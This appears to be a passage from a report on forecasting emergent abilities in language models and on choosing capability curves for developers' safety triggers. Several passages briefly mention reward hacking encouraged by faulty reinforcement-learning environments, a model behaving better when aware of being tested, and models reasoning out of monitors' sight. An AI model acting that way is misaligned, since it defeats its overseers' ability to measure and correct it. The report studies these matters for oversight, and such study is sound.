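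*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, lists 137 emergent abilities, according to a 2025 survey titled *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues warn that better training data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with less computation. A forecast based on scale alone will therefore predict an ability too late if the developer improves its data.

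### The metric explanation

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens. If the researcher gives credit only when the whole answer matches, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

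accuracy ≈ p^L

The probability p depends on the loss per token through p = exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly as the loss falls. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Suppose the first three rows describe three successive models. A forecaster who extends the exact-match scores of 3% and 11% in a straight line expects the third model to score 19%. The model scores 35%, so a surprise rule with a margin of 5 points fires. Extending the per-token accuracy in a straight line instead gives 0.9, which the formula converts to the correct forecast of 35%.

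Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gives a fully correct ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will therefore score zero about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One is exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first. For Google's LaMDA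 models, the jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the formula is a simplification, because errors on different tokens are not independent. Still, the evidence from arithmetic is strong, so a developer can often anticipate an apparent jump in the strict score by tracking a smoother quantity and calculating the score it implies.

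### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they couldn't use this improvement to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence against a purely metric-based explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. At the same pretraining loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions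 of the GSM8K math word problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured a continuous quantity, the probability that the model gave to the right option, and it began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that such an improvement doesn't always mean the model is getting better at the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise still found emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used a probability-based metric.

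In these experiments, the score starts to climb once the loss falls below the threshold, and it rises gradually rather than all at once. A developer that knows the threshold can therefore use a forecast of the loss to predict when the climb will begin. However, the developer can learn the threshold only from a model that has already passed it, so it cannot use this method to predict when a skill that no model has yet shown will appear. The figure of 2.2 also applies to only one corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture.

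Other studies have found sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal activity, including the abruptly forming circuits described in the previous section. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases, and that researchers still can't say which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

### When only complete success counts

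A jump that comes from the metric can still be dangerous. Snell and colleagues point out that in many settings that matter for policy, the score people care about is all-or-nothing. For example, a network attack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may achieve nothing. If the ten-token answer in the table were a ten-step attack, the rise from 3% to 60% would be a real change in what an attacker could do, even though each step had improved smoothly.

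As the reliability of each step improves, the success rate on longer tasks rises later and more steeply. For a task of 100 steps, increasing the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of success from 0.6% to 37%. This calculation overstates the difficulty if a model can correct its mistakes or try the task again. An attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

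The debate over metrics therefore matters more for forecasting jumps than for assessing their harm. If success on a whole task jumps because smooth improvements on its many steps multiply together, a developer can forecast the jump by measuring the individual steps. The developer still needs safeguards for when the whole task becomes feasible.

### One size, two outcomes

Most graphs of emergent abilities show a single model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. For one task, addition, they trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size.

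At many sizes, some networks handled the longer numbers well and others failed, with few in between. Larger networks succeeded more often. The most common result jumped abruptly at a certain size, but the share of networks with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The one real threshold was a minimum of three layers and two attention heads per layer, below which no network succeeded. Most seeds needed a considerably larger network.

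On a second task, which involved counting, the researchers followed individual random seeds across model sizes. With the same data and settings, one seed showed a clear case of emergence, while another produced nearly a straight line.

Repeating the full training of a large language model many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into one cluster that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or more. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher.

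Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so many of the copies in the upper cluster had learned little more than to answer in the right format. This makes the result weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. But strict scoring didn't cause the clusters, since they also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. The loss on ordinary training text, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak. Two runs can therefore do equally well on ordinary text loss, the measure developers forecast best, and still differ in whether they have a particular skill.

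An average over seeds can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. Suppose that successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 0, and that the share of successes at four successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average scores are 9, 27, 54 and 81, which lie close to a straight line. A forecaster who knew these averages exactly would predict 54 for the third size, but each run at that size scores either 90 or 0. The forecast is therefore 36 points too low if the run succeeds and 54 points too high if it fails. A safety trigger that fires when a score exceeds the forecast by more than 5 points would fire on 60% of runs at that size, even though a score of 90 is an ordinary result there.

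Developers usually can't even calculate the average, because they train one large model per generation. In this example, the runs at the first two sizes would both fail 63% of the time. A success at the third size would then look like a jump from nothing, though the chance of success had been rising. A failure would also be weak evidence that the size was too small, since another run with the same data and settings might well have succeeded.

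Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both the probability that a training run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models. Bigger models succeeded more reliably in their experiments, as did the larger Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied. A very large model may therefore acquire most elementary skills whatever its random seed. Chance is more likely to affect the skills it can only just learn, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast.

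The same reasoning helps explain why broad averages are easier to predict. If a model has a 60% chance of acquiring each of 100 independent skills, it will usually acquire 50 to 70 of them. Real skills are related, so the actual range is probably wider, but still far narrower than the all-or-nothing result for a single skill.

### Forecasting from smaller models

The most direct method of forecasting a larger model's performance is to train a series of small models in the same way, fit a curve to their scores and extend it. OpenAI used this approach to forecast GPT-4's performance on coding problems, working from models that Snell and colleagues say used 1,000 times less computation. The forecast was possible because smaller models could already solve some of the problems, and if they had all scored zero, there would have been no trend to extend.

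*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that other researchers have also extrapolated accuracy successfully under controlled conditions. However, it cautions that post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, brings out hidden abilities to very different degrees, so models with similar computation can score very differently. The paper therefore estimates a boundary near the best performance that models reach at a given amount of computation. This boundary is more useful for safety than an average because the developer needs to know what a model could do after good post-training.

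Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the direct method works. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores followed a simple curve:

score = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here x is the loss on validation text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved in this smooth, predictable way. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to extrapolate, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

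Several of these patterns involve no sudden gain, so the 61% that failed the test is not an estimate of how often dangerous surprises happen. The pattern also depended on the experimental setup, which is a more serious problem for forecasters. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one project and rose and fell in another, although both used some of the same training data. On a test of conversational questions, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed the ranking of two training corpora. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from only two projects and that better techniques may eventually make such forecasts routine. For now, they advise researchers to check that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it.

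### Using many models or fine-tuned ones

Few organisations can afford a long series of training runs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, and found that three combinations of these scores explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself. Within a family, it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. The method then proceeds as follows:

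1. Calculate each model's position on the three combinations from its benchmark scores.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates these positions to the scores on a harder task.
3. Use the curve to predict how a stronger model will do on that task.

Ruan and colleagues report that they accurately predicted performance on several tasks previously described as emergent, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this approach predicts scores more accurately than scaling laws based on computation or parameter count.

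The GPT-4 result was only partly a forecast. The curve came from weaker models, but the prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which nobody could measure until GPT-4 existed. To use the method before training, a developer must first predict the new model's scores on the simpler tests from the planned amount of computation, and the errors of the two steps combine. The method also assumes that the new model follows the same pattern as the old ones, which would not be true if the trend broke.

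Snell and colleagues took on the hardest case, in which every available model scores at chance. Their method relies on the tendency of fine-tuning to bring out a skill early, and more fine-tuning examples bring it forward further. They describe the score as a flat line with a bend:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the pretraining loss at which the skill appears. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, measured how E moved, and fitted

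E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. To predict when the skill appears without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples that a user would put in the prompt. They then compared the prediction with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had kept out of the fit.

On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value. The models used to predict the skill were trained with 4.3 times less computation on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If a developer quadrupled its training computation every year, these gaps would give between about six months and a year of warning. If it increased computation tenfold from one model to the next, even the largest gap would cover less than one generation.

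An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill needed for APPS, a set of hard programming problems, would appear about 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2 model. That gap corresponds to an increase from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the prediction, because Meta never trained a larger Llama 2. The method also requires a known task with training examples, and Snell and colleagues suspect it will work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

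### Tests from 2026

Even when the timing of a skill depends on the random seed, it can be predicted to some extent once training has begun. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would form an induction head. An induction head relies on a helper head in an earlier layer, which formed a median of 975 training steps before it. The order in which the 30 runs formed their helper heads almost perfectly predicted the order in which they formed induction heads. A rule based on the training loss predicted that order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

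Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. The rule predicted that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and this was correct for all ten seeds of a wider network and for nine out of ten on a new artificial language. Most earlier work on warning signs lacked this kind of forecast, with a date, a margin and a test on events that hadn't yet happened.

The rule failed in a different artificial language, where the helper was useful for other reasons. The alarm sounded in all ten runs there that Howe had set up so that an induction head couldn't develop. Also requiring a second sign, an early improvement in copying, removed these false alarms. The interval of about 975 steps depended on the settings too, since halving the learning rate more than doubled it. The alarm's timing was more consistent when measured as a proportion of the time to the skill. Across 80 runs,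 the alarm typically came at 84% of that time, so an alarm on day 50 would mean that the skill was due around day 60.

Public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families show the same order of events. But the method applies only when researchers already know a skill's precursor, and Howe limits the claims to small models. All 30 runs in the main experiment eventually acquired the skill, so the result concerns when models acquire it more than whether they do.

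Changes in training data can also shift when a skill appears. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) predicts how much later a skill will appear if some of the examples that teach it are removed, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The prediction starts from the learning curve of a comparable model trained on all the examples. The method can therefore help a developer that changes its data between two similar runs, but it can't predict when a skill will appear if no comparable model has learned it.

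Using current language models as forecasters has not solved the problem. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the scores from the early part of a run and asked for the later ones. Across eight collections of runs, neither did better than repeating the last score. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were 27% larger when it had full information about the run than when it saw only the curve. Where scores stayed flat, the models forecast gains. Such forecasts would make real jumps harder to detect with a surprise rule, because the gain would have to exceed an inflated prediction.

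| Method | What the forecaster needs | Lead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from small runs | Smaller models with scores above chance | Up to 1,000 times the computation (GPT-4) | Predictable scaling on 18 of 46 tasks (Lourie and colleagues) |
| Observational scaling laws (Ruan and colleagues) | Benchmark scores of many models, and of the new one | None before training, unless the new model's simpler scores are also forecast | Better than laws based on computation or size |
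| Fine-tuning small models (Snell and colleagues) | A known task with training examples | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks |
| Known precursor in the network (Howe) | A known mechanism and a run in progress | About 16% of the time to the skill | 19 of 20 new runs within a 300-step range |

None of the 2026 tests covers the pretraining of a model near the current frontier. The researchers in these tests forecast the training of language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

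### Writing forecasts for a surprise rule

A developer can set a meaningful surprise rule for pretraining loss and for average scores across many tests, because it can check its earlier forecasts of these and base the margin on their errors. A large miss would then be good evidence that something had changed. But a jump in one dangerous skill could easily fail to trigger such a rule. If the score on one test out of 100 rises from 0 to 90 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.9 points, well within any realistic margin.

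Dangerous skills therefore need their own forecasts, and a single expected score is a poor way to express them. Following Zhao and colleagues, a developer could record the probability that the next model will acquire the skill, and the score it expects if that happens. For example, it might give a 5% chance that the model completes a certain cyberattack. If the model does complete it, the rule fires because the developer considered this very unlikely. Judging whether such estimates are reasonable takes a long record of forecasts, in which about one in five of the skills given a 20% chance should have appeared.

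The forecast should also specify the metric and the amount of fine-tuning, because either can create or remove a jump. For a task with several steps, it would help to predict both the reliability of each step and the chance of completing the whole task. If each step improves as expected and the chance of completing the task rises steeply, the developer's understanding was sound, although the model may still need new safeguards. If the steps also improve far more than predicted, the developer has much less reason to trust its forecast for the next model.

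If every model so far scores at chance on a skill, the developer may have no forecast worth testing. A surprise rule that doesn't fire would then offer little reassurance, and the developer would have to rely on testing the skill directly and often.

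## Which capability curve to watch

A level trigger works on almost any capability scale. If a developer stretches or squeezes the scale but keeps the scores in the same order, it can convert the limit to the new scale, and the trigger will fire on the same model. A rate trigger is much more sensitive to the choice of scale, because the same change can double the measured speed or make steady improvement look like acceleration.

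### How the scale sets the speed

Test designers often relate ability to accuracy with a logistic curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 0, and a developer's models start at an ability of −3 and gain one unit every quarter.

| Quarter | Ability | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
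| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

The quarterly gain in accuracy triples and then falls back to where it started, though ability grows steadily. An acceleration rule applied to accuracy, with a k of 2 and the first quarter as its baseline, would fire in the second quarter. A level rule avoids this problem because an accuracy of 50% and an ability of 0 are the same limit, and the models reach it in the third quarter on either scale.

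If a developer replaces a score C with some function f(C), the slope changes as follows:

new slope ≈ f′(C) × old slope

Here f′(C) is the steepness of the conversion at the current score. When f is a straight line, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the steepness is constant. The developer then has to convert the limit of a rate rule, but an acceleration rule needs no adjustment because the ratio between two slopes stays the same. When f is curved, the ratio changes too, and the curvature alone can trigger an acceleration rule or prevent it from triggering.

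In the example, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, rises by exactly one unit a quarter, so the developer could remove the bend by plotting this quantity. This works only because the example assumes a logistic curve. Nobody can observe a real model's ability directly, and several curves may fit its scores about equally well. Every measured speed therefore depends on an assumption about the scale, and the three most prominent candidates rest on different assumptions.

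### Pretraining loss

To calculate the loss, a developer takes text that the model has not trained on and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Perplexity is e^loss. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o on a sample of its own code, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5 if the loss uses natural logarithms. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

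Unlike a benchmark score, loss has no ceiling at 100%, but it has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody knows where the floor is, so the slope of the loss curve is hard to interpret. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 removes a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, and half of it if the floor is 0.70.

Comparisons also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200 nats. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,600, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to a limit set on loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead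 of tokens solves this.

Differences in training data are harder to correct for. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the models had learned from different data, they compared them on ten simple benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed dataset. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large developers have made similar progress, part of any fall in their models' loss may come from training data that happens to resemble the test text more closely.

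### A capability index

A capability index covers what a model can do after all of its training, including reinforcement learning. The ECI uses a method from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which resembles the item-response theory behind many standardised exams. It estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

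C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The calculation takes an incomplete table of models' benchmark scores and finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can get comparable values of C without taking the same tests, as long as scores from other models link those tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

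This approach corrects the distortion in the quarterly table by counting a rise from 5% to 12% as equal to one from 27% to 50%. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on it. But other quantities need not rise linearly with ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, for example, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

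The size of a gain in points depends on the estimate of α. If α is 0.1, a rise from 27% to 73% on a benchmark means a gain of 20 points of capability, but if α is 0.2, the gain is only 10. A new benchmark that few models have taken gives a poor estimate of α, and so a poor estimate of speed. Epoch AI also recalculates everything when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. A developer that uses the index in a rate trigger should therefore calculate the old and new slopes from the same version of the index.

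The choice of benchmarks also matters. If researchers add many coding tests just as developers concentrate on coding, the index gives more weight to the skill that is improving fastest, and progress appears to speed up. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

Different curves can give different accelerations for the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated in 2024 by about 90% on the ECI but about 40% on METR's time horizon. An acceleration rule with a k of 1.5 would have fired on the ECI but not on the time horizon. Splitting the data by type of model gives an even larger difference. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for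 other models.

The date of the acceleration also changes when the data is split by company. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI slope roughly doubled in 2024 for OpenAI's models, but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. A developer's trigger set to fire when the slope doubles could therefore have fired a year earlier if it tracked the whole industry than if it tracked Anthropic's models.

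Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same statistical method with different data. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal and public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. Outsiders can't recalculate AECI scores because they lack the internal results.

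### Time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the calculation. METR assembled 228 software tasks and timed engineers on them, typically with about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked valid measurements and used an expert's figure. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted

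log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are constants for that model. The time horizon is the length at which p is 50%, which works out as 2^(a/b) minutes. If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. Such a model completes 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, that update raised the time horizon by more than all previous progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was a gain of 1.3 doublings, which seems far more reasonable. But using a logarithmic scale also involves an assumption, that every doubling is an equal gain in ability.

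Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models to test the usual assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. They allowed the line to bend and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did on all 12 measures they used.

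If ability grew steadily, a correctly estimated horizon would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then slow down, so an acceleration rule could trigger even though ability had not accelerated. METR's published chart largely avoids this problem by coincidence. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, suitably rescaled, almost match METR's horizons. The slope of METR's chart may therefore be a fair measure of progress on its tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

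The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a straight line for longer tasks. A developer would also have to build such tasks first. The longest existing ones take about 30 hours, and METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists errors in human times and the mix of tasks among the possible sources of bias in estimates from METR's data. Both problems will probably be worse for tasks that take people weeks, because few people will attempt each one.

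### OpenAI and Anthropic on loss

As the tasks used to measure the time horizon ran out, the two leading American developers turned to loss. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of models from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the methods developers use to build AI products mostly draw on intelligence that models gain by learning to predict text. Loss measures that learning directly. It summarises many capabilities in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also be a warning sign of abilities that nobody is testing for.

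GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Such a limit is a level trigger, but a developer could also base a rate trigger on the same loss curve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

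Some readers doubted the curve's shape. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting the series, and acknowledged having little test data. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measured the loss on code, which its recent models had trained on more heavily. Ivanov provides some evidence against Ord's concern in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Across 19 openly available models, losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly.

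Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because the companies use different data and units. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons it would make a poor limit.

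The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the figures behind this argument:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
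| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A trigger based on the rate of change in loss would have done no better. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so anyone watching only loss would have seen little sign of the rise of reasoning models.

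Ivanov estimated how much loss misses. For the same 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

where c is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best openly available models improved, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. Roughly half of the progress would therefore not appear on a loss curve. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, or for developers that can improve their models only through later training.

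Kaplan also argues that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test data in an unfamiliar format. None of these needs to weaken the finished model, and customers don't care about pretraining loss. But to lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or report false results. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell a deliberate distortion from an ordinary change of method.

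Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push developers towards riskier training. They would put smaller base models through more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards encourage reward hacking and other misbehaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has linked some recent incidents to faulty ones. A rate trigger on loss would create a weaker version of the same incentive, because only fast progress in pretraining would set it off.

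The evidence on this point is mixed. Anthropic ran automated audits on four models that were post-trained at the same time. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out reasoning that monitors could read. Kaplan acknowledges this, but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

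He proposes to keep loss as an early warning and to track three further things:

- the overall capability of finished models, on an index such as the ECI
- their ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures are a snapshot, so Anthropic would have to repeat the measurements several times before anyone could base a rate trigger on them.

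Kaplan considers training computation a worse guide than loss. Algorithms have improved so quickly that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number to define a frontier model.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite these problems, arguing that developers could add other measures later. For a rate trigger, though, Kaplan's figures are strong evidence for using an index of finished models as the main curve. Loss is still worth watching alongside it, because it is available earlier and because the fall in OpenAI's loss accelerated far more in 2026 than the ECI did. That could mean pretraining gains have yet to show up in finished models, or that a given fall in loss now adds less capability.

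### How a developer could flatten a jump

An index is harder to manipulate than loss, but a developer still decides what to report and when. Suppose a developer's models normally gain 16 points a year on the index, so a rule triggered by a doubling of that rate would apply at 32 points a year. Six months after its last model, the developer has a new one that scores 18 points higher, a rate of 36 points a year.

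| What the developer reports | Gain | Interval | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model, at once | 18 | 6 months | 36 |
| The full model, after a three-month delay | 18 | 9 months | 24 |
| A weaker checkpoint now, the full model four months later | 10, then 8 | 6 months, then 4 months | 20, then 24 |
| The full model, without the benchmarks on which it gained most | 14 | 6 months | 28 |

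Only the first of these reports triggers the rule, though the developer has the same model in every case and never states a false score. The developer could also lower the score by testing the model with less time to think or with weaker tools. Anthropic calculates the AECI of its own models from their best internal configuration but uses the public configuration for OpenAI's models, so the configuration already differs within a single chart.

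Developers may make any of these choices for ordinary commercial reasons. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, examines a METR chart of AECI scores on which two unreleased models share dates with public ones, and takes each pair to be checkpoints of the same model. The scores within a pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Over a three-month window, a 1.7-point difference changes the measured slope by almost 7 points a year.

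Delays in applying research to models can also create a jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the loss of OpenAI's models fell so steeply in 2026 because two years of research reached them all at once. On a chart that dates each model by its release, this looks the same as faster research.

One remedy is to date a model by when it finished training or when staff first used it. By August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost as low as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the best model it had released by early December. A rule that covered only released models would have missed the internal model. The developer should also specify in advance the benchmarks, the version of the index, the test configuration and which checkpoint counts.

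### Shared test data and outside access

A common test set would make losses comparable across companies if everyone measured loss per character. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could create one fairly easily. The text would have to be new and secret, because a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Ivanov used only text from after the models' training data ended. The test set should also cover several fields, since his results for individual datasets didn't always agree as closely as those for the broader collections.

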